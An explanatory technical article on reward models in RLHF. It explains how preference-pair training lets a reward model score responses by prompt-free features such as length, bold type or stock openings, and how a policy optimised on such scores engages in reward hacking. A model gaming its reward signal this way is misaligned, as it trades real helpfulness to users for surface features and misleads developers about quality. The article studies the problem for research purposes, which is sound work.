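# Reward models that judge the response and ignore the prompt, and how this leads to reward hacking

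## What is a reward model, and what is a response-only feature?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number scoring how good the response is for that prompt. Developers use these scores to train language models for qualities that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as helpfulness and tone. They first fit the reward model to human judgements, then adjust the language model until its responses score well.

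A reward model's score may not measure how well the response answers the prompt. The model can reproduce a large share of the judgements in its training data from the response alone, by scoring responses higher for length, bold type or a confident tone, whatever the user asked. A language model trained on that score will tend to write longer, more confident responses with more bold type, which are not necessarily more helpful.

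### From human judgements to a trained model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models and that later recipes build on. It starts with a language model that has already learned to follow instructions by imitating human-written answers, and three steps follow.

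Developers first collect preference pairs. Each pair consists of one prompt and two responses, with the preferred response labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". OpenAI had about 40 contractors rank sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so nine responses give 36. Two contractors agreed only about 73% of the time, so the labels are noisy.

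Developers then build the reward model by taking a language model and replacing the layer that predicts the next word with a small layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the text into one number. The input is the prompt followed by the response. Ouyang and colleagues trained such models on the preferences of some groups of contractors, and the models predicted which response a held-out group preferred 69.6% of the time.

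In the last step, the language model being trained (the policy) writes responses to a further set of prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. InstructGPT's developers used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels in this step, so any error in the scores directly affected the policy's training.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF as now one of several training components, alongside reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and reports that leading models go through many rounds of training. Reward models are still used where no checker exists. For instance, the final training stage of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 mixed checkable problems with general prompts, and a reward model trained on preferences scored the responses to the general prompts.

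### The Bradley–Terry model

A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, links scores to judgements. For a prompt x and two responses y₁ and y₂, it reads

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The left side is the probability that a labeller who has read x prefers y₁ to y₂. On the right, r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y under prompt x, and the difference between the two scores is the reward gap. The logistic function σ turns the gap into a probability: a gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. This is an adequate approximation of how people choose.

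Training looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. In practice that means minimising the average, over all preference pairs, of the loss

L = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ),

where y⁺ is the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one. With equal scores the loss is 0.69. It drops to 0.05 when the chosen response leads by 3 and rises to 3.05 when it trails by 3. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, accordingly describes reward modelling as logistic regression on reward differences. The labels supervise the gap and never the score itself.

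### Putting the score to use

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model generates n responses to a prompt and only the one with the highest score is kept. This leaves the language model unchanged.

Reinforcement learning does change it, and developers usually restrain the change with a KL penalty. The policy π then maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ).

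Here E[ r(x, y) ] is the average score of the policy's responses, and π_ref is the language model before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of π_ref, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The penalty matters because a reward model is accurate only on text resembling its training data, and training the policy for high scores will move its responses away from such text.

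Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution to the problem above. For any reward r, the best policy is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x).

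Computing Z(x) would require a sum over every possible response. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out of the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Developers can therefore use this difference in the Bradley–Terry loss and train the policy directly on preference pairs. The policy then contains an implicit reward model, fitted to the same kind of data with the same loss as an explicit one, so flaws in the data would presumably affect it too.

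### Three parts of a score

It helps to write the score as a sum:

r(x, y) = a(x) + b(y) + c(x, y).

The first part, a(x), depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for every response to that prompt. For example, a reward model might give higher scores to all answers about cooking than to all answers about tax. The second part, b(y), is the prompt-free reward, which depends only on the response. The third part, c(x, y), is the prompt-related reward, which depends on the prompt and response together and can reflect whether the response does what the user asked. The last two names come from Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*. They use only two parts and include a(x) in the prompt-related reward, which doesn't change their results because they work with reward gaps.

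Suppose one prompt asks for the capital of Australia in a single word, and another asks for an essay on how Australia got its capital. We score two responses, the word "Canberra" and a competent four-paragraph essay, under each prompt. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Prompt | Response | a(x) | b(y) | c(x, y) | r(x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | "Canberra" | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
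| One word | Essay | 2 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Essay | "Canberra" | −1 | 0 | −2 | −3 |
| Essay | Essay | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The single word scores 3 higher than the essay under the first prompt, and the essay scores 5 higher under the second. Both orderings are right, but the essay gets a bonus of 1 regardless of the prompt. Without that bonus, the better response would lead by 4 under each prompt.

If that bonus rises from 1 to 5 and nothing else changes, the essay leads by 9 under the essay prompt. It also wins under the one-word prompt, by 5 to 4, and the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that 73% of labellers who asked for one word would prefer four paragraphs. The prompt-related part still has the right sign in every row, but under the one-word prompt the prompt-free part outweighs it.

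The split needs a convention, because moving a constant from b(y) to c(x, y) leaves every total unchanged. In the table, c(x, y) averages to zero for each prompt and for each response, which determines the split for the four entries. Choosing a convention for a trained reward model and a real dataset takes more care.

### What preference pairs cannot detect

Subtract the scores of two responses to the same prompt:

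r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = [ b(y₁) − b(y₂) ] + [ c(x, y₁) − c(x, y₂) ].

The prompt term a(x) cancels. Changing it from 2 to 200 for the one-word prompt leaves the gap at 3, so the predicted probability and the loss stay the same. No number of preference pairs can therefore determine a(x). Rafailov and colleagues show more generally that two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt imply the same preferences and, under the KL-penalised objective, the same best policy. The best policy is the same because adding f(x) to the reward multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) in the policy's formula by exp( f(x)/β ). Best-of-n is also unaffected, since it compares responses to one prompt.

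The free offset causes trouble when scores are compared or combined across prompts or reward models. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), a paper on combining several reward models, points out that the median or minimum of their scores is meaningless if each model has a different offset. It therefore adds a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls the offset towards zero.

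A similar problem arises when developers pool responses to many prompts and keep the highest-scoring ones as training data. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) took 378 prompts with four human-rated responses each and kept the top 30% of responses by reward-model score. They then subtracted from every score an estimate of its prompt's average, computed from separately generated responses. This left the rankings within each prompt unchanged, but for six open reward models it replaced between 23% and 50% of the selection and lowered the mean helpfulness of the kept responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. In these models, the per-prompt offset, which a pairwise loss does not constrain, therefore carried some information about which prompts had received good answers.

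The prompt-free part b(y), by contrast, does not cancel. If the chosen response in a pair has the larger b(y), increasing that advantage lowers the loss by exactly as much as an equal advantage in c(x, y) would, so a single pair is not enough to tell the two apart.

In practice a(x) may not stay harmless either. Wang, Shi and colleagues argue in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a network reading the prompt and response as one text will struggle to learn a term for the prompt alone. If every response to "write an academic paper" is an academic paper, the network can learn the offset as a bonus for that format and apply it to other prompts. When a prompt asked for an advertising phrase about healthy eating, their own reward model scored an advertisement −3.15 and a technology article −3.01, so it preferred the article. One example does not establish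 the mechanism, but this is the mistake we would expect if the mechanism is real.

### Response-only features, shortcuts and reward hacking

A response-only feature is a property that a reader can identify from the response alone. Length is the standard example. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024, largely from Google DeepMind) calls such properties "context-free artifacts" and also lists bold type, bullet points and stock openings. Whether a response addresses the question is not a response-only feature, because judging it requires knowing the question.

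A response-only feature can be measured without the prompt, though its value may still depend on the prompt. For example, we can count the words in a response without seeing the prompt, but whether a longer response is better depends on what the user wanted. A good reward model would therefore handle length mostly through c(x, y), rewarding it under the essay prompt and penalizing it under the other. Problems arise when the model rewards length through b(y), because a given length then adds the same amount to the reward for every prompt.

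A reward model that relies on a response-only feature has learned a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on test data from the same source as the training data but fail under different conditions. For example, an image classifier that recognises cows by the grass they stand on may miss a cow on a beach. Liu and colleagues point out that if the chosen response is the longer one in 80% of pairs, a reward model that only counts words will be right 80% of the time. It would also score well on held-out pairs from the same dataset.

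Grass is a spurious feature, and length often is too, because they accompany the right answer in the training data without making it right. A reward model that learns them is fitting real patterns in its data. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a study of how to remove such biases, treats them as surface cues that predict the chosen response in a widely used preference dataset. A good fit to human labels also doesn't prove that the labels record what matters, as *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) cautioned about early work of this kind.

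Reward hacking can occur when a policy optimises the reward model's score, which is a proxy for a true reward that nobody can measure directly. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, use the term when optimisation shifts a policy towards outputs that raise the proxy reward but degrade the true objective, though stricter formal definitions exist. They consider the exploitation of surface features such as verbosity and formatting the most common form of reward hacking. The shortcut is a fault in the reward model, and it can exist without being exploited. Reward hacking also requires a policy, or a best-of-n search, that finds and exploits the fault.

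Some response-only features, however, such as correct spelling, sound grammar and coherence, deserve some reward under nearly every prompt, so even an ideal reward model would have a b(y) that varies between responses. Some matters of style also deserve credit. Lambert compares a curt and a warm reply to a user who is panicking about a presentation, and argues that the manner of an answer affects how people take in its content. Liu and colleagues set a stricter standard, in which the ideal reward model ignores context-free artifacts altogether. That seems right for a stock opening phrase but too strict for spelling. A reward model is at fault when it rewards a feature more than the feature is worth. If good prose merits a bonus of 1, the reward model in the table is sound, but the one that gives 5 for the same prose will score an essay above a one-word answer even when the user asked for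 one word.

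## Why does training on preference pairs let a reward model ignore the prompt?

Training corrects a reward model's mistakes, such as giving too much credit for length or polish, only when they raise the loss on the recorded pairs. A model that largely ignores the prompt can still reach a low loss, for four reasons. The two responses in each pair answer the same prompt, both are usually on topic, some features of the response alone predict the label, and neural networks learn such simple features early.

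### One prompt per pair

Suppose a dataset contained the two responses about Australia's capital twice, once under the prompt that asks for a single word and once under the prompt that asks for an essay. The two labels would be opposite. A reward model with no prompt-related part gives the essay the same lead d over "Canberra" both times, so its average loss is

½ [ −log σ(d) − log σ(−d) ].

The average loss is lowest at d = 0, where it equals 0.69, the same as for guessing. A model has to use the prompt to do better on these two pairs.

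Preference datasets seldom contain the same response under two prompts. Mao and colleagues point out that there are vastly more possible responses than any dataset contains, so different samples typically contain different responses. If no response occurs under two prompts, a model could score every chosen response 5 and every rejected one −5 without using the prompt. The scores in each pair would differ by 10, and the loss would be about 0.00005. Ranking several responses to each prompt doesn't prevent this, because a model can fit any consistent ranking by giving lower-ranked responses lower scores, again without using the prompt.

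However, a reward model that had only memorised scores for its training responses would do no better than chance on the held-out pairs that developers use to check it. To pass this check without using the prompt, the model has to rely on something that chosen responses share across prompts.

### Two answers to the same question

The most obvious use of the prompt is to check whether the response addresses it. In preference data, this check rarely determines which response is preferred because both responses in a pair are on topic, as Liu and colleagues observe. Usually a language model wrote both for that prompt.

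A simple model shows the effect on training. Let the score be a weighted sum, w₁ · relevance + w₂ · length. A step of gradient descent then changes each weight in proportion to

(1 − σ(gap)) × (feature of the chosen response − feature of the rejected response).

If the two responses are equally relevant, the difference in relevance is zero and the weight on relevance, w₁, does not change. If the chosen response is longer, the weight on length, w₂, rises. After many such pairs, the model may score a long answer to some other question above a short answer to the right one, and the training data will have contained no pair that corrects this error.

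Real reward models have an advantage over this one because they start from language models, which already represent a good deal about how questions and answers fit together. Relevance also comes in degrees. A response can be on topic and still miss a condition that the user set, and a pair in which only one response meets the condition does train the prompt-related part. How much a reward model learns about prompts therefore depends on how many such pairs its dataset contains.

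### What a length-only rule achieves

Liu and colleagues' example, in which the chosen response is the longer one in 80% of pairs, can be worked out in terms of the loss. Let a rule give the longer response a constant lead d. Its average loss is

0.8 · [ −log σ(d) ] + 0.2 · [ −log σ(−d) ].

The loss is lowest where σ(d) = 0.8, which gives d = 1.39 and a loss of 0.50, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The table repeats the calculation for other shares. Its last column shows the reduction in loss from guessing in bits, calculated by dividing by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2.

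| Pairs with a longer chosen response | Best lead d | Loss | Saving over guessing (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

The 80% was hypothetical. In the 700,000 pairs on which Liu and colleagues trained their own reward model, around 60% of the chosen responses were longer, so a length-only rule would reduce the loss by only about 3%. The 60% is an average over eight sources. Chosen responses were clearly longer in HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which together supplied more than half of the data. In SHP, which pairs Reddit comments, the chosen comment scored higher despite being posted later, so a longer time on display can't explain its lead. Formatting, stock phrases and tone are also features of the response alone, and they may add to what length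 predicts.

A rare feature can still be worth learning. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues added the words "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of a random 10% of the chosen responses. If no rejected response opens this way, a rule that rewards the phrase can't separate the two responses in 90% of pairs but is right in the other 10%. This rule can lower the loss to 0.62, a larger reduction than a rule based on length can achieve when it is right in 60% of pairs. The researchers then added the phrase at random to new responses and used the reward model for best-of-n sampling. It favoured the phrase more strongly than a second reward model, which they had trained on data rebalanced to remove such cues.

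### Baselines that leave out half of the input

The idea of testing a dataset by hiding part of its input comes from research on natural language inference. In this task, a classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In 2018, several groups trained classifiers on the hypothesis alone. These classifiers did much better than guessing, even though the label describes how the hypothesis relates to the premise. The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses had left patterns in them that predicted the label, which Gururangan and colleagues called annotation artifacts.

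The equivalent test for preference data is a response-only baseline, a model that predicts the label without seeing the prompt. Its accuracy on held-out pairs indicates how accurate a reward model could be while ignoring the prompt, but not whether any given reward model does ignore it. Some of that accuracy is legitimate, because good spelling deserves credit under nearly every prompt, whereas in natural language inference any success of the hypothesis-only classifier is a fault in the data. Liu and colleagues apply a stricter standard, but they concede in an appendix that safety also deserves credit under nearly every prompt.

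In *Data Checklist*, Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) measured how much various parts of the input reveal about the label. They fine-tuned one copy of T5-base, a small language model, with the input and another with an empty input, then compared their losses on held-out data. The difference, in bits, is the information about the label that this type of model can use from the input. On SNLI, a standard dataset for natural language inference, the full input gave 0.969 bits. The words shared by the premise and hypothesis gave 0.289 bits by themselves, which confirmed an artifact reported in earlier work.

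Preference labels were much harder to predict. On SHP, the full input gave only 0.117 bits, and the difference in length between the two responses gave 0.066. In terms of the table above, a length-only rule would save 0.066 bits if it were right in 65% of pairs, and 0.117 bits corresponds to about 70%. The length difference alone thus gave more than half as much information as T5-base could extract from the full input. The text added 0.069 bits when the model was already given the length difference. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the shorter response until the lengths matched, the text still gave 0.031 bits.

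Length mattered less in the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH dataset, in which crowd workers chose between two responses from language models. Length gave 0.037 bits there, and the text added 0.079. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the length artifact is more common in web data than in crowdsourced data. All these figures depend on T5-base, and a larger reward model may well extract more information from the text, reducing length's share.

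Zhang and colleagues also found that, in the harmlessness part of the HH dataset, the profane words in the two responses helped predict the label but were not enough to predict it on their own. They welcomed this result, even though profanity is a response-only feature. The dataset would have missed an important kind of harmful speech if profanity had been no help, and its notion of harm would have been simplistic if profanity had been enough.

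Datasets can differ greatly in how well the response alone predicts the label. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of automatic shortcut discovery, searched the six parts of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, for surface features that predict the label. In the Focus part, length and formatting dominated the results. In Precise_IF, which covers precise instruction following, none of the 95 candidate features passed the statistical tests. This would be expected if the label depends on an instruction in the prompt, but the search may also have missed signals that its feature language could not express.

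### Simple features come first

A reward model that learns to rely on length could still learn what else predicts the preferred response later. But what a network learns first changes the training signal for everything it learns afterward.

Neural networks prefer simple features to complex ones, a tendency called simplicity bias. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) reports that a network's outputs settle much faster on spurious features than on the core features that define the task. It also proves, for a simplified model of training, that a spurious feature dominates early learning when it is frequent in the data and stronger than the core feature. Strength matters because, in the weighted sum above, the weight of a feature that varies twice as much between responses grows twice as fast, and each unit of that weight moves the score twice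 as far. At the start of training, the feature's contribution to the reward gap grows four times as fast.

Once the reward model has learned a simple feature such as length, the factor 1 − σ(gap) weakens training on pairs that the feature already ranks correctly. The factor is 0.5 at the start of training but 0.05 on a pair where length gives the chosen response a lead of 3, so that pair trains the prompt-related part only a tenth as strongly as before. The factor also gives more weight to pairs where the shorter response was chosen. If the chosen response is longer in 80% of pairs and length gives the longer response a lead of 1.39, the factor is 0.2 on those pairs and 0.8 on the other 20%, which therefore supply half of the total training signal.

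The model could learn from the exceptions what each prompt required, or it could memorise those particular responses, since each occurs under only one prompt. Arithmetic alone can't determine which happens.

This mechanism isn't specific to language. An image classifier can come to rely on grass in the background in the same way. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* treats verbosity, an agreeable tone and sycophancy as cases of one phenomenon, in which a reward model relies on features that happen to correlate with human labels.

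### Two constructed datasets

Mao and colleagues studied ordinary reward model training on two altered versions of SHP. They started from LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about a billion parameters, and ran each experiment with three random seeds.

For the first version, they took every SHP pair with a longer chosen response and added a quarter as many pairs with a shorter one, so the chosen response was longer in 80% of pairs, as in the worked example. At four points during training, they split the reward gaps of a random sample of pairs into a prompt-free part and a prompt-related part. The prompt-related gap grew gradually. The prompt-free gap grew much faster on pairs with a longer chosen response and fell on the rest, as it must if the model is learning to reward length. The pairs with a shorter chosen response had not stopped the model from learning this shortcut.

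The finished reward model was right on 50.6% of the pairs in the RewardBench benchmark, where guessing would give 50%. A model trained on the same data reached 55.8% when the researchers prioritized pairs with a small prompt-free gap. The dataset could therefore be used to train a better reward model than ordinary training produced.

It is less clear how much the added length bias contributed to the poor result. In their second experiment, Mao and colleagues also trained a model on unaltered SHP pairs, and it scored 52.0%. The model trained on the biased set scored 1.4 points lower, while scores varied by about one point between seeds. SHP may already contain most of the harmful bias, or a model of this size may learn too little from SHP for the extra bias to affect its score.

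In the second version, Mao and colleagues put the same two responses under two prompts. For each pair in a random half of SHP, they added a copy with the labels reversed and a new sentence at the end of the prompt. In that sentence, they asked for the shortest possible response if the chosen response had been the longer one, and the longest possible response otherwise, which makes the reversed label reasonable. A reward model that ignores the prompt cannot fit both copies, so its average loss on them cannot drop below 0.69.

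| Training data | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP pairs only | 84.9 | 31.3 | 42.8 | 49.0 | 52.0 |
| With reversed copies | 80.7 | 28.5 | 40.2 | 36.5 | 46.4 |

The added pairs lowered accuracy in all four categories of RewardBench, and the drop in Reasoning accounts for more than half of the fall in the average. The prompt-free part of the reward became higher for the responses that people had originally rejected, whereas a model that distinguished the two kinds of prompt would have retained what it learned from the original pairs. Mao and colleagues attribute this shift to the added pairs being easy, since length alone determines which response is preferred in them.

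This explanation is plausible, but some of the damage may have another cause. A model has to read the added sentence to know whether the short or the long response should win, so it may have learned the length instruction well and neglected subtler preferences. The experiment does show that removing the first of the four causes, by giving the same two responses opposite labels, is not enough for ordinary training to produce a reward model that uses the prompt well.

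### When quality and length rise together

Liu and colleagues describe the problem with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. The prompt X and the two responses Y₁ and Y₂ determine a contextual signal S, which measures how much better one response serves the prompt than the other. The responses alone determine an artifact signal A, such as their difference in length. The label C depends on S. Under hypothesis H₁, but not H₀, A also directly affects C.

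Their Proposition 3.1 states that ordinary reward model training cannot always distinguish H₀ from H₁. The proof consists of an example. Let the probability that the first response wins be

σ( β_S · S + β_A · A + α ),

leaving aside a noise term, and let S and A be perfectly correlated, so that A = kS + m for some positive k. Suppose H₀ is true and β_A = 0. The probability is then σ( β_S · S + α ). But the expression

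σ( (β_S − k) · S + A + α − m )

has the same value for every pair, and in it the artifact has a weight of 1. With A = S and β_S = 2, for example, the formulas σ(2S), σ(S + A) and σ(2A) all make the same predictions. The last of them is a prompt-free rule. A model that has learned it will go wrong as soon as S and A come apart, as they do when a user wants a one-word answer.

Perfect correlation is an extreme assumption, and length in real data is far from it. In Liu and colleagues' training set, the chosen response was the longer one in 60% of pairs, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.2 between being longer and being chosen. Labeling errors hide part of the link between length and quality. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time, as they would if each independently picked the better response 84% of the time. With labels that noisy, the longer response would be chosen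 in only 84% of pairs even if it were always better, and the observed 60% would imply a correlation of about 0.3 between length and quality. This estimate is rough because it applies one dataset's noise level to another. But with 700,000 pairs and direct measurements of S and A, a simple logistic regression could easily separate two signals with a correlation of 0.3.

However, a reward model can't measure S directly. It has to infer from the text how well each response serves the prompt, which is hard, while length is easy to detect.

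Suppose the differences in quality and in length each have variance 1, their correlation is 0.3, and the model has only a measurement of quality with error variance v. The best linear estimate of quality then gives length a weight of 0.3v / 0.91 for every unit of weight on the measurement. This relative weight is zero at v = 0, about a third at v = 1, and about 1.3 at v = 4. More data from the same distribution will not reduce the weight on length, because this is already the best linear estimate on that distribution. A weak correlation is therefore enough to produce a shortcut when the model's measurement of quality is noisy. This seems to describe what happens in practice better than the perfect correlation in the proof.

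Recent theoretical work also finds that more data does not solve the problem. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse direct preference optimisation for policies whose implicit reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. They find two channels through which spurious features gain weight, which Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, express as properties of the differences between chosen and rejected responses. In the mean channel, a spurious feature predicts the winner directly, as when chosen responses are longer on average. In the leakage channel, differences in the spurious feature correlate with differences in the core features, so the spurious feature also predicts the winner. Both channels depend only on the distribution of the pairs, so adding more pairs from that distribution does not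 remove them.

However, if the labels followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, with a score the model could compute from the core features alone, unlimited data would drive the weight on length to zero, as in any correctly specified logistic regression. Real preference data are unlikely to meet either condition.

### Biased labels and biased learning

Two faults can lead a reward model to favour long responses. The labellers may have preferred length for its own sake, in which case a model that fit the labels perfectly would reproduce that preference. Or the labels may be sound, and training may wrongly attribute to length a preference that was due to quality.

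Tien, He and colleagues isolated the second fault using simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). A program, rather than people, compared pairs of robot movements using a known true reward. The researchers trained a reward model on 52,326 of these comparisons, then trained a policy on the learned reward.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Policy's success with learned reward | Policy's success with true reward |
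|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards scored the failing policies above the successful ones, so the fault was in the rewards, not the policy training. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. Fast movement correlated weakly with high reward in the training data, and the reward model had given it a positive weight. In the feeding task, nearly all training movements approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour a low signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of a low absolute distance, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

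Tien and colleagues call this causal confusion, meaning that a model depends on correlates of the reward instead of its causes. They greatly improved the reaching policy by removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds. But when they hid a relevant input, the food, from the reward model for feeding, the policy's success rate fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, although a policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food. The reward model had put too much weight on the inputs it had, much as the calculation with a noisy measure of quality predicts. These tasks have no equivalent of a prompt, so they are evidence about spurious features in general, not about neglect of the prompt.

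In theory, too, correct labels don't prevent the problem. Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026), in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, stress that their result holds even if the training set contains no misspecified preferences. Label errors can still make the problem worse. When Tien and colleagues added several kinds of simulated human error, accuracy on new pairs stayed high but the policies got worse. One reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than another with 98.5%.

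A reward model can also inherit a bias from its base language model. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models rank responses from their own base model, or from its family, slightly higher than other reward models do. The tendency persisted among reward models grouped by the source of their training data, so the people who labelled the data cannot be its only cause. The data also had an effect, as reward models trained on preferences from the Tulu project favoured Tulu's responses more than those trained on another dataset did.

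The two faults are hard to separate for length in natural datasets. Longer Reddit comments may get more upvotes because they contain more information or because readers are impressed by length, and the 0.066 bits in SHP are compatible with both explanations. To test this directly, researchers could lengthen a response without adding anything useful and ask people to compare the two versions under the original prompt. If people are indifferent but the reward model still scores the longer version higher, training has added the bias, and labelling the same kind of pairs more carefully would not remove it.

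## How can the response-only part of a reward be separated from the rest?

To find out how far a trained reward model relies on the response alone, we need to calculate the prompt-free reward from the model's scores. The model outputs only the total reward, r(x, y), which can be split into a prompt-free part and a remainder in many ways. Mao and colleagues choose one split by scoring the same two responses under many prompts and averaging the gap between their rewards. They use gaps instead of single scores because the prompt offset a(x) is the same for both responses and cancels.

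### Why not average the scores?

Mao and colleagues reject the obvious method, which is to average a response's scores over many prompts, because a few extreme scores can determine the mean. In their example, response y₁ scores 1,000,000 under 0.1% of prompts and 0 under the rest, while y₂ scores 1 under the other 99.9%. The mean is 1,000 for y₁ and about 1 for y₂, even though y₂ scores higher under 99.9% of prompts.

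The mean may be the right choice here. Someone who takes the scores at face value and has to pick a response without knowing the prompt should pick y₁. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what happens when something that affects the labels is hidden from the reward model, and they consider the mean a natural and often desirable way to average over it. They imagine a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so training on their preferences makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This helps the majority slightly but seriously harms the students who need the grant.

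However, a reward model's largest scores don't reliably measure how much better one response is than another. The loss is already close to zero when two scores differ by 10, so training on preference pairs hardly distinguishes a gap of 10 from a gap of 1,000,000. If y₁ scored 10 instead of 1,000,000 on its few good prompts, its mean would drop to 0.01 and y₂ would have the higher mean. The mean can therefore depend on the size of the largest scores, which the training data barely constrain.

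### Averaging preferences

Mao and colleagues first turn each gap into a preference probability, which limits the influence of any one prompt. In their example, the gap between y₁ and y₂ is −1 under 99.9% of prompts, which gives y₁ a 27% chance of being preferred. Under the remaining 0.1%, its chance is nearly 100%, but the average is still 27%, so the model prefers y₂ overall.

They then look for a number d that removes this overall preference when subtracted from every gap:

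E[ σ( Δr(x, y₁, y₂) − d ) ] = ½.

Here Δr(x, y₁, y₂) is the reward gap in favour of y₁, and the average is over prompts x. The prompt-free gap is d, and the remainder, Δr − d, is the prompt-related gap. Mao and colleagues describe the prompt-free gap as the model's preference when the prompt is unknown, and the prompt-related gap as the extra information about preference gained by specifying the prompt. In the example with the extreme score, d is −0.998, close to the gap of −1 under nearly every prompt.

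Suppose two equally likely prompts give gaps of +3 and +1. Then d = 2, which leaves prompt-related gaps of +1 and −1. These correspond to preference probabilities of 73% and 27%, which average to 50%. If the gaps are instead +2 and −2, then d = 0 and the whole preference is prompt-related. In the earlier example of "Canberra" and the essay, the gaps were +3 and −5, so d = −1, which matches the essay's prompt-free bonus of 1.

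A shorter method would be to average the probabilities and convert that average back into a gap, but this leaves some of the overall preference in place. For gaps of +3 and +1, the average probability is 84%, which corresponds to a gap of 1.67. Subtracting 1.67 leaves gaps of +1.33 and −0.67, which still favour y₁ with an average probability of 56%.

With two equally likely prompts, d is always the mean of the two gaps, so an extreme score would distort it just as badly. Using more prompts protects against this. If the gaps under three equally likely prompts are +6, −2 and −2, their mean is +0.67, but d is −0.90, which favours the response that scores higher under two of the three prompts. This is because d is the maximum-likelihood estimate of the centre of a logistic distribution. It is close to the mean when the gaps are similar and behaves more like the median when they are far apart.

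### The conditions in terms of information

Mao and colleagues derive this equation from conditions on mutual information. The mutual information MI(A; B) measures how much knowing a random quantity A reveals about another, B, and is zero when the two are independent. The paper defines four random preferences between y₁ and y₂, where Δr₁ is the prompt-related gap, Δr₂ is the prompt-free gap, and Δr = Δr₁ + Δr₂.

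| Preference | Probability of favouring y₁ | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| W | σ(Δr) | the reward model's preference, given the prompt |
| W̃ | E[ σ(Δr) ] over prompts | its preference with the prompt averaged out |
| Z | σ(Δr₁) | the preference due to the prompt-related part |
| Z̃ | σ(Δr₂) | the preference due to the prompt-free part |

The split has to satisfy two conditions:

MI(Z; W̃) = 0,

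MI(Z̃; W̃) = MI(Z̃; W).

Under the first condition, the prompt-related preference gives no information about the model's preference averaged over prompts. Under the second, the prompt-free preference gives no more information about the model's full preference than about the averaged one, so it contains nothing that depends on the prompt.

A useless split also meets both conditions. If Δr₁ is infinitely large and Δr₂ is infinitely negative for every pair, Z always favours y₁ and Z̃ always favours y₂. Both are then constants, which carry no information, so all the mutual information terms are zero. Mao and colleagues exclude this split by choosing, among those that meet the conditions, one that maximises the entropy H(Z) (the uncertainty in Z). The entropy of a two-way choice is highest, at one bit, when each outcome has a probability of 50%.

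Theorem 1 states that the second condition holds whenever the prompt-free reward depends only on the response. This is because the prompt then does not affect Z̃, so averaging W over prompts does not change how often the two preferences agree.

Theorem 2 states that the reward from any model with bounded scores can be split so that the prompt-related part favours y₁ with an average probability of one half for every pair of responses, and that this split is optimal. Z therefore carries no information about W̃, which meets the first condition. Z is also equally likely to take either value overall, so its entropy is at its maximum. Replacing Δr₁ with Δr − d gives the equation for d.

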